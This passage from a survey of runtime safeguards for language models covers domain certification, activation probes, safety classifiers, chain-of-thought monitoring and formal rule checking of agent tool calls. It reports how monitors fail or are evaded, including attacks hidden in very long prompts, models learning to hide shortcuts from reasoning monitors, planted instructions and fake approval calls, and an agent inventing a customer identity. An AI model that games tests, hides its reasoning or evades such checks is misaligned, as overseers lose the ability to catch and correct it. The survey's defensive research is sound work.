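### Domain certification for every prompt

The bounds so far each apply to a single prompt, and an attacker can always try another. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how likely a chatbot is to give a particular off-topic response to any possible prompt.

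Their method, VALID, adds a second model as a guide. The guide learns only from text on the permitted subject and never sees the user's prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. When the main model proposes a response *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*, the system compares the probability that the main model gives it, L(y | x), with the guide's probability, G(y). It accepts the response only if:

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

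The deployer chooses *k*, which sets how far the two models may differ per token. The main model generates up to *T* responses, stopping when the system accepts one. If the system rejects all *T*, it declines to answer.

The bound follows from the rule. On any one try, the system can output *y* only if the main model's probability for it is no more than 2^(kN) × G(y). With *T* tries, the probability is at most *T* times as large:

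P(system outputs y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y), for every prompt *x*

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the prompt, so rewording the prompt cannot raise the limit.

Suppose the library trains a guide on conversations about library services, sets *k* to 5 and allows one try. An attacker gets the main model to propose 20 tokens of tax advice, and the guide gives each token a probability of about 0.001. G(y) is then about 10⁻⁶⁰, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, so the system will output that text with a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰. For a 20-token answer about renewing books, the guide might give each token a probability of 0.1. The limit is then about 10¹⁰, which does not restrict the answer because no probability exceeds 1.

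Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set *k* so that the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic texts. For 95 percent of the off-topic test texts, the bound was then below 1 in 10 billion.

A system with a stricter bound rejects more good answers. The medical system used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. Without the guide, the model scored 73.4 percent on a medical benchmark. When the researchers required a bound of 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic test response, the score fell to 66.7 percent because the system rejected some correct answers. At 1 in 10 billion, it fell to 47.7 percent.

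The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic response separately, not their total probability. If a million different off-topic responses each had a limit of 1 in 100,000, the limits would add up to 10, which doesn't constrain the total because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding the limits over all off-topic responses is impractical, so they check the largest limit in a finite set of examples. They suggest that a service handling 10 requests a second would need a limit of about 1 in a billion to give an off-topic response from such a set no more than about once a year. However, that calculation holds for only one response, and the guaranteed total for a set of 1,000 would be 1,000 times as high.

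The guide also makes mistakes because it evaluates only the response, without the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a tax chatbot may say "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The system might also accept that response when someone asks how often to shower. Training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would help.

A small guide may also fail to distinguish a statement from its opposite. For example, if a medical chatbot recommended a drug to patients who should avoid it, the guide might accept the answer because it reads like ordinary medical text.

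## Monitoring inputs, internal values and outputs at run time

A chatbot that has passed every test can still fail in use. After 3,000 test prompts without a failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) say in *RvLLM* that real use is too open-ended for any test suite to represent fully. Faults can also enter after the last test, as Anthropic's serving bugs did in 2025. A runtime monitor checks each request or response as it occurs, so it has to judge only one case at a time and may catch a failure whose cause nobody predicted.

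### Score, threshold and response

A monitor scores each request or answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system may block the exchange, pass it to a slower and more accurate check, or save it for a person to read. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms.

Harmful requests are usually rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor detects 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. That produces 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. With a detection rate *d*, a false-positive rate *f* and a harmful share *h*:

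share of alarms that are true = d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a monitor caught all 100 harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, only 9.1 percent of its alarms would be correct.

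If the service blocks everything the monitor flags, it turns away more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one. Having people review the 1,095 alarms at three minutes each takes about 55 hours. A second automatic check takes less staff time. If it confirms 95 percent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones, about 90 true and 10 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but when one wrongly flags a harmless request, the other often will too.

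The threshold therefore depends on how much worse one kind of error is than another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built monitors for requests that seek help with cyberattacks, and chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

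### Unfamiliar inputs

Some input monitors look for known kinds of harmful requests. Others look for unfamiliar inputs, because test results are a poor guide to how a model will handle inputs unlike those tested. This second approach, called out-of-distribution detection, usually scores inputs by density, distance or confidence.

A density score measures how improbable a text is. A common one is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, which for *n* tokens is:

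−(1/n) × log P(t₁ … tₙ)

Dividing by *n* stops long texts from scoring high merely because they are long. Harmless text, such as a line of poetry or an unusual surname, can still score high. One word repeated a hundred times is an unusual input, but it scores low because it becomes easy to predict.

A distance score compares the model's internal values for an input, h(x), with those for a set of familiar inputs. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

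√((h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ))

Here μ is the average of the familiar inputs' values, and Σ describes how those values vary together. For a single number, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. If familiar questions average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a question at 18 has a score of 4. Two questions that differ in one crucial word may have similar internal values and therefore get almost the same score.

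A confidence score is one minus the probability of the model's preferred answer. The library's message sorter might give "complaint" a probability of 0.55, for a score of 0.45, which suggests that the message is unlike its training examples. However, the sorter has only two classes, so it may give one of them a high probability even when the message fits neither, such as a soup recipe. In a chatbot, low confidence in the next token can simply mean that several wordings are equally good.

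All these scores need a set of familiar inputs, and a general-purpose model has no obvious one. Its pre-training text covers almost every subject, so hardly any topic is new to it. But almost every long prompt is new as an exact sequence of words, and users expect the model to handle such prompts.

The deployer can avoid the problem by choosing a narrower reference set. The library could use the questions its chatbot has received, so that an alarm would mean a new question is unlike the earlier ones. This is useful to know, but it doesn't predict errors. If the library began lending musical instruments, the monitor would flag questions about violins that the chatbot might answer well. It would not flag a question about a fine that ran over a Sunday, even if the chatbot answered it wrongly.

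### Classifiers that read internal values

An activation classifier, or probe, is a small classifier whose input is the model's internal values. The simplest kind calculates:

score = σ(w · h + b)

For each token, *h* is the list of internal values at one layer, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Developers run the model on labelled examples, record its internal values, and adjust *w* and *b* until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The model already computes *h*, so the monitor adds little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as a monitor.

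One study tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chosen probe missed 8.6 percent of short attack requests, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when used as the monitor. Across all the tests, the probe's weighted error was slightly higher than the model's, at 2.64 percent against 2.04. The probe also wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests. A combined system used the probe for clear cases and passed about 8 percent of requests to a language model. Its error was lower than that of either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the monitors that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

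Probes can fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then hid attack requests in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 percent of these attacks, and a more complex probe that used attention missed 88 percent.

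Averaging the scores of all the tokens in a long prompt can hide a few high ones. If 50 suspicious tokens score 10 each and the other 899,950 score 0, the average is about 0.0006. The chosen probe averages over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this example is 10. It missed only 3 percent of the long attacks. Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless text has many chances to score high by accident. One probe that kept the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

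*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory, so each token's score also reflects earlier parts of the conversation. The researchers divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk rather than the whole conversation, so the probe could learn to flag a harmful request without also flagging the refusal that followed.

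The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless conversations. On new data, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44 percent of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general language model given the same policy in words, caught 72.7 percent of the harmful chunks. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56 percent and language-model monitors flagged at most 0.09 percent, although the monitors scored each session as a whole.

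The comparison of detection rates is biased in the probe's favour, because the same language-model judge labelled both the training data and the test data, so the probe had learned the standard used in the test. The judge also left out chunks it could not clearly label, which are probably the hardest. On a separate set of short requests, the gap was much smaller. The probe caught 78.7 percent of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7 percent of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5 percent and flagged 2.9 percent.

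Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed working servers that held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, the system produced 0.6 percent less text per second. Without the extra processor, it produced 4.8 percent less, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Another test replayed attacks that an automated red team had recorded against Beam. The attacks' success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent when those flagged by the probe were counted as blocked. The red team had received no feedback from the probe, so the lower figure may not hold against attackers who adapt to the probe.

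### Safety classifiers for requests and responses

A safety classifier reads text instead of internal values. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for responses. Developers list permitted and forbidden kinds of content, a language model generates examples of each, and the classifiers learn from these examples. The response classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can stop a harmful response before the user has read all of it. The system increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

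A classifier that sees only the response lacks context, as VALID's guide model did. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each response together with the request. This used about 50 percent more compute than the earlier design.

Checking in stages made up for the extra compute. In one version, a small classifier read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The small classifier used a third as much compute per exchange, so the two together used 1/3 + 1/10, or 43 percent, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. In the final version, a linear probe does the first check, and a probe and a language model do the second together. This system uses 1/40 of the compute of the single classifier that reads both sides of the exchange, and so roughly 1/27 of the compute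 of the earlier design.

In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, or 500 in a million. If 100 of those million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would be false alarms. The flag rate is still a large improvement on 0.38 percent, but it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system misses.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Safety classifiers do little to catch factual errors, because a wrong opening time, for example, looks just like a right one. A monitor can instead send the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Most of them should agree if the model has learned the fact well, and they should vary if it is guessing. Zhang and colleagues cite two tools that work this way, SelfCheckGPT and CheckEmbed.

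One way to measure the disagreement is to group answers with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose the monitor queries the library's chatbot ten times about the daily fine. If nine answers are 20 cents and one is 25, the entropy is 0.47. If four are 20 cents, three are 25 and three are 50, it is 1.57. A threshold of 1 would flag only the second set. The monitor groups answers by meaning because "20 cents" and "a fifth of a dollar" are the same answer.

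The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the training data contained an old leaflet with a fine of 50 cents, all ten answers might be 50 cents, and the entropy would be zero. Entropy can also be high when no answer is wrong, for example when ten requests for a novel to read on holiday produce ten different titles. Each check also requires generating extra answers, so the method suits short factual questions better than long reports.

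### Rules written by domain experts

When experts can state what a correct answer must satisfy, a monitor can check the answer against their rules. RvLLM provides a language for such rules that people without training in logic can use. An expert describes each basic statement in ordinary words and then connects the statements with "if … then". Zhang and colleagues take an example from Singapore's railway law, which forbids chewing gum on railway premises:

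InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

The expert defines InRailway(x) as "a person x is in some part of railway premises", and defines ChewGum(x) similarly. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It reads the context and the model's response, and lists the people or things they mention.
2. It marks each basic statement about them as true, false or unknown.
3. It applies the rules to the true statements and derives whatever follows.
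4. If a derived statement contradicts a known one, it reports an inconsistency. If the derived statement is new, it puts a question about it to the model and checks the reply.

In the example, a man named Alex chews gum on a crowded train, and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. Both people are on railway premises. The rule implies that Alex is not chewing gum, but in the story he is, so the monitor finds a violation. It is unknown whether the stranger is chewing gum. The rule implies that the stranger is not, but that conclusion is true only if the stranger obeys the law, so the follow-up question is necessary.

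Rules can also expose errors in arithmetic. Suppose a model outputs that 15.2 is greater than 15.12. Multiplying both numbers by 10 preserves their order, so the monitor can prompt the model to compare 152 with 151.2. If the replies conflict, at least one is wrong. As with metamorphic testing, this check does not require the right answer in advance.

Zhang and colleagues report that RvLLM raised the share of railway violations detected by 15.7 to 50.2 percent, depending on the model. It found nearly all the errors in answers to 100 number comparisons. It detected 52.2 percent of the wrong solutions to inequalities, because the rules covered only part of the algebra involved.

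The logic in step 3 is exact, but steps 1 and 2 depend on interpreting ordinary language. If the monitor misidentifies who was chewing the gum, its logic will be correct but start from a false fact. The method works better for the library's rules on loans and fines, which are few and explicit, than for advice on what to read. Rules about the order of an agent's actions need monitors that track the sequence of events.

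### Estimating robustness during use

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates how easily small changes to an input would alter a classifier's answer. Its designers first used it on image classifiers, and Levy, Ashrov and Katz adapted it to text in *Towards Robust LLMs* (2025). The published version of that paper, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2026), presents RoMA as a possible monitor for models in use. RoMA needs only the model's confidence scores, not access to its weights.

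The method makes up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing words with others that have similar word vectors. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the score of the runner-up class. With two classes, the answer changes when this score passes 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then:

share of variants that keep the answer ≈ Φ((0.5 − m) / s)

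Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the runner-up's score averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is Φ(2), or 97.7 percent. RoMA first tests whether the scores look normally distributed. If they don't, it transforms them and tests again.

The formula can also give an estimate when no variant in the sample changes the answer. If *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.05, the estimated failure probability is about one in a billion. That figure depends on the normal curve being accurate far beyond the observed scores, and 1,000 samples cannot confirm this.

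Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, a formal method that divides the range of possible inputs into regions and calculates the exact share of inputs that change the answer. They used twelve problems on small networks that do not process language, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks each have about 300 neurons. Exact Count finished six of them within 24 hours, and RoMA's estimates for those six were within one percentage point of the exact values. RoMA took about eight minutes on each, while Exact Count took between 3.5 minutes and just over an hour and was faster on two.

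An error of one percentage point is small for a network that keeps its answer half the time, but it would be far too large to confirm a robustness of 99.9 percent. RoMA also overestimated robustness on four of the six problems. On one of them, it estimated a failure rate of 9.6 percent when the exact rate was 10.6 percent. The six unfinished problems had no exact values for comparison.

The language models in the study were two versions of BERT with 110 million weights, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. On average, one kept the right answer for 97.2 percent of the variants and the other for 96.6 percent. The scores passed the test for a normal distribution on 82 percent of the sentences for one version and 75 percent for the other. For typing errors, the scores failed the test even after the transformation, but the estimates were still within 0.2 points of the values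 that Levy and colleagues found by trying every possible single-letter replacement.

RoMA processed all 1,821 sentences in under 36 minutes, or about 1.2 seconds each. That may be fast enough for the library's message sorter, but running 1,000 variants of every request to a large chatbot would take about a thousand times as much computation. RoMA's result is also an average over random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Randomised smoothing covers the worst change within its radius.

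### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehavior. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using coding tasks in which a model might take a shortcut, such as passing the tests without solving the problem. They found that a monitor with access to the reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it watched, as when they used GPT-4o to monitor OpenAI's o3-mini.

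*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitors that read a model's reasoning, but warns that they miss some misbehaviour and that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile. These monitors work only if the reasoning mentions what the model is going to do. In the BEAVER experiments, for example, the draft code in a model's reasoning often stopped before the insecure line that appeared in its answer. If developers penalise a model during training for reasoning that mentions shortcuts, it can learn to take them without mentioning them.

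Google measured this effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The analysis appears in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

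Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. If these signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have missed about four times as many shortcuts, and anyone who counted only the related terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

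In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the pressure caused the decline. The run Google analysed was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in a large model.

Other changes may reduce what a monitor can read. In September 2026, a TechCrunch report, which Slashdot reposted as *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), described a technique called recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra model. A model that uses this technique can repeat some of its internal calculations before it writes the next token, so part of its reasoning need not appear as text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening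 in AISI's pre-release tests.

Developers may not notice such a change unless they test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

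## Checking the actions of agents against formal rules

Agents act through tool calls, such as a request to a shop's software to refund an order, and these calls are firmer evidence than the agents' written reasoning. A call names one tool from a fixed list, and its arguments have declared types, such as a number for the amount. The software that carries out the calls can log each one with its result.

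Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, note that an agent's reasoning affects the world outside the model only through tool calls. A program can determine with certainty whether a call refunds more than 100 dollars, whereas a text classifier can only estimate whether a paragraph is harmful. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but it cannot prevent the message from being insulting, because the message is free text.

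### The refund rule as an automaton

Suppose an online shop gives its agent the rule "no refund before the customer's identity is checked". In temporal logic, W is the weaker form of "until", which does not require the check ever to happen:

(not refund) W verified

A small automaton can enforce this rule. It has three states and moves each time the agent makes a call.

| Current state | Successful identity check | Refund | Any other call |
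|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Verified | Violation | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

In a compliant session, the agent searches the catalogue, checks the customer's identity, reads the order and pays the refund. The automaton's states after these four actions are Unverified, Verified, Verified and Verified. In a violating session, the agent searches the catalogue, reads the order, pays the refund and then checks the identity. The states are Unverified, Unverified, Violation and Violation. The late check cannot undo the violation, because the rule is a safety property.

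A monitor that blocks a refund because the agent has not checked the customer's identity should not treat the refund as paid. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes attempted actions from completed ones. An automaton that tracks attempts stays in the Violation state after the blocked refund, so it would also reject a valid refund later in the session. An automaton that tracks completed calls stays in the Unverified state, so the agent can check the customer's identity and try again.

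The rule itself has a gap, because the automaton would let a customer pass the identity check and then request a refund on someone else's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter rule for reading an order: the customer lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and it must belong to the customer the agent looked up. Comparing values across calls takes more than three states, so the paper uses first-order logic, which can express statements about all orders and customers.

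Blocking calls cannot enforce every rule. If an agent must send a receipt after each refund, it breaks the rule by omitting a call, so there is no offending call to block. The monitor of Xiao and colleagues treats such a requirement as pending and reports a failure if the session ends without a receipt.

### Rules that stop the agent or ask a person

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule can be triggered by a bank transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan. Evaluating the rules takes milliseconds.

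Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and a response. AgentSpec runs the response whenever the trigger occurs and the check holds. It does not prove that the rules cover every danger. The researchers tested it on agents that run code, control a household robot or drive a car.

The agent tried to run code in 422 of 750 tests with risky coding instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 percent. The rules flagged 91 percent when two categories were excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six through as harmless.

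With the rules on, the household agent completed no hazardous tasks. Without them, it completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 percent without the rules to 54.3 percent with them. The rules also prevented violations in every driving scenario tested.

The researchers wrote these rules for the same kinds of risk that the tests contained, so the results show what the language can express but don't measure how well its rules catch unforeseen dangers. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87 percent of risky code and 71 percent of household hazards, and kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

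### Constraints applied while the model writes the call

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, checks each call before the agent can make it:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C looks up any records the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It combines the rules, the log so far and the proposed call into one logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, determines whether the session could still end in compliance.
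5. If it could not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it records an error message instead, which changes nothing in the shop's records.

Agent-C can discard part of a call and regenerate from there when the model is open-weight, but it has to request a whole new call when the model is available only through a company's API.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log complied with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call Agent-C releases. The proof is short because Agent-C releases a call only after the solver has approved it. The theorem assumes nothing else changes the records in the meantime, and it does not protect against badly written rules. For rules that require a later step, such as sending a receipt, it shows only that compliance is still possible, and the agent may never take that step.

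The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. Every session with Agent-C complied with the rules, as the theorem predicts, including those in 34 extra tasks in which the customer tried to get the agent to break them. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 percent of the extra retail tasks.

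The same team also wrote the policies as AgentSpec rules. With these rules, 65 to 86 percent of ordinary sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3 models complied with the policies, though AgentSpec's designers might have written better rules. Agent-C's checks raised the average time per task for the largest Qwen3 model tested from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Predicting violations from earlier runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) tries to intervene before a violation is imminent. One of its rules forbids a household agent to stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment of a recorded run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the paper's example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in kitchen", so that move gets a probability of about 17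 percent. These probabilities form a Markov chain. ProbGuard adds a small amount to each count so that possible but unseen moves don't get a probability of zero.

From the chain, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off with probability 0.9, which ends the danger, and leaves with probability 0.1. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and stays away too long with probability 0.4. If *a* is the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen and *b* from outside, then:

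a = 0.9 + 0.1b

b = 0.6a

The solution is about 0.96 for *a* and 0.57 for *b*. A monitor that intervenes below 0.7 would act as soon as the agent left the kitchen, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would act only after the agent had stayed away too long.

With enough recorded runs, the method guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. Wang and Wei calculate that this takes 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. They used only 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee does not cover the monitors they tested. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant in the agent's history.

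The driving tests used Apollo, which contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100 percent.

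The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Stopping it at the first warning prevented most violations but also kept it from doing most of its work. Adding a warning to its prompt instead allowed more useful work but also more unsafe behaviour.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
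| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn it in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

### Policies compiled into verified code

VeriGuard, from Google, does the proof before deployment. According to Dantas and colleagues, a language model writes a policy as a program, and the system verifies the program against a formal contract and then uses it to filter the agent's actions.

For the refund rule, the program could be a function that reads the log and the proposed call. Its contract would allow a refund only if the log contained a successful identity check. A proof that the function meets this contract would cover every possible log, and each later check would be an ordinary function call.

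Dantas and colleagues judge that VeriGuard comes closest to combining a full proof with plans that agents make as they go, but its policies must be finite and written in advance. They rate its coverage of rules about sequences as partial and find that it does not cover false credentials. Their review gives no completion rates for VeriGuard, so it cannot be used to compare how many tasks agents fail to complete under VeriGuard and under the other designs.

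### What recorded sessions allow a monitor to check

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied established monitors to recorded sessions without running any agent. The sessions came mainly from two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, and STAC contains 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually. The researchers wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can also compare data and measure time. Each rule requires approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information outside.

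On STAC, three monitors (MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu) flagged the same 347 attacks, or 71.8 percent. On AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, MonPoly's rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless sessions, or 29.3 percent. With that false-alarm rate, the rules could select sessions for people to review, but blocking every flagged action would disrupt too much ordinary work.

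Most of the false alarms result from how the sessions were recorded. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment, as a list of forbidden words would. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless sessions. Timing rules could not be tested on these logs, which have no timestamps.

Translating calls into events can also introduce errors. An early version treated any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, so it matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

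Even a log with approvals may mislead the monitor. One STAC attack includes a call named "confirm_for_deletion" before the deletion, so the rule raised no alarm. Ferrando warns that a model's claim that someone approved an action is not evidence that they did. Rules about where data came from have the same weakness. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line stopped a simple version of such a rule from flagging 94 to 99 percent of the sessions it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the data to the lookup that produced it fixed this without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

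An alarm must also come early enough to prevent harm. On AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4 percent of successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7 percent. To prevent harm in the latter cases, a monitor would have to hold back the call.

### Several kinds of monitor for one agent

Ferrando argues that one formal language rarely suits all the rules for an agent. In his example, an agent repairs faults in computer systems. A temporal monitor can require approval and a recent backup before each repair, while an ordinary program can more easily check what the agent's report contains and who receives it. Ferrando's framework, AgenticRV, sends each monitor only the information it needs, converts the verdicts to a common scale and combines them into one decision. In his experiment, removing either monitor left some requirements unchecked.

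Filtering information can cause errors. If a rule accepts an approval only when it is among the last six events, a filter that removes later events can make an old approval appear recent enough.

Ferrando also proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every action with an effect passes through a checkpoint.
- The system checks and carries out actions one at a time, so the log cannot change in between.
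- The monitor rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection or a monitor failure reliably stops the action.

If an agent can reach the refund system by an unmonitored route, the first condition fails, however good the rule is. The third condition depends on the rule and the monitor, and the framework does not verify either of them.

### The safe success rate

Blocking unsafe calls is of limited use if the agent then cannot complete its task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measure both outcomes together. For *n* tasks:

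safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × (1 − vᵢ)

Here rᵢ is 1 if task *i* ends with the correct records, vᵢ is 1 if the session contains any violation, and each is 0 otherwise. An agent that completes 25 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 24 of those 25 sessions has a success rate of 25 percent and a safe success rate of 1 percent.

The study ran 2,970 sessions on τ-bench with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Some sessions included a verifier, the same language model prompted to accept or reject each proposed call. The agent could revise a rejected call. After three rejections in a row, the last version went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 sessions.

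The verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant calls in the retail tasks. But the safe success rate was below 5 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and task type. The agent failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85 percent of interventions. The designs with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest design.

Invented identifiers were the main cause of violations. In one retail session, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the shop's software accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The final records were correct, but nobody had checked the customer's identity. A verifier that reads only text has difficulty telling whether an identifier came from the customer, came from the records or was invented by the model.

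The safe success rate was close to zero with or without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or slightly higher, so the data do not support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces it. They also interpret the result as agents seeking other unsafe routes once a monitor blocks the first. The "John Doe" session had no verifier, so blocking did not cause the agent to invent the name.

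The 94 percent is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. An automatic audit found invented or untraceable identifiers in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail sessions, but the paper appears to count only three retail sessions with a safety rejection. The verifier probably missed most of what the audit counted. The audit may also have been too strict, because it required identifiers to come from the shop's records, which could rule out an order number the customer had typed.

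### Why Agent-C's results differ

Kamath and colleagues' measure of usefulness also counts only tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule, so it can be compared with the safe success rate. The table gives both measures, first without checks and then with the verifier or Agent-C.

| Model | Study | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sah and colleagues | 0.0% → 0.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
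| GLM-4-9B | Sah and colleagues | 2.6% → 2.9% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Kamath and colleagues | 11.3% → 42.1% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
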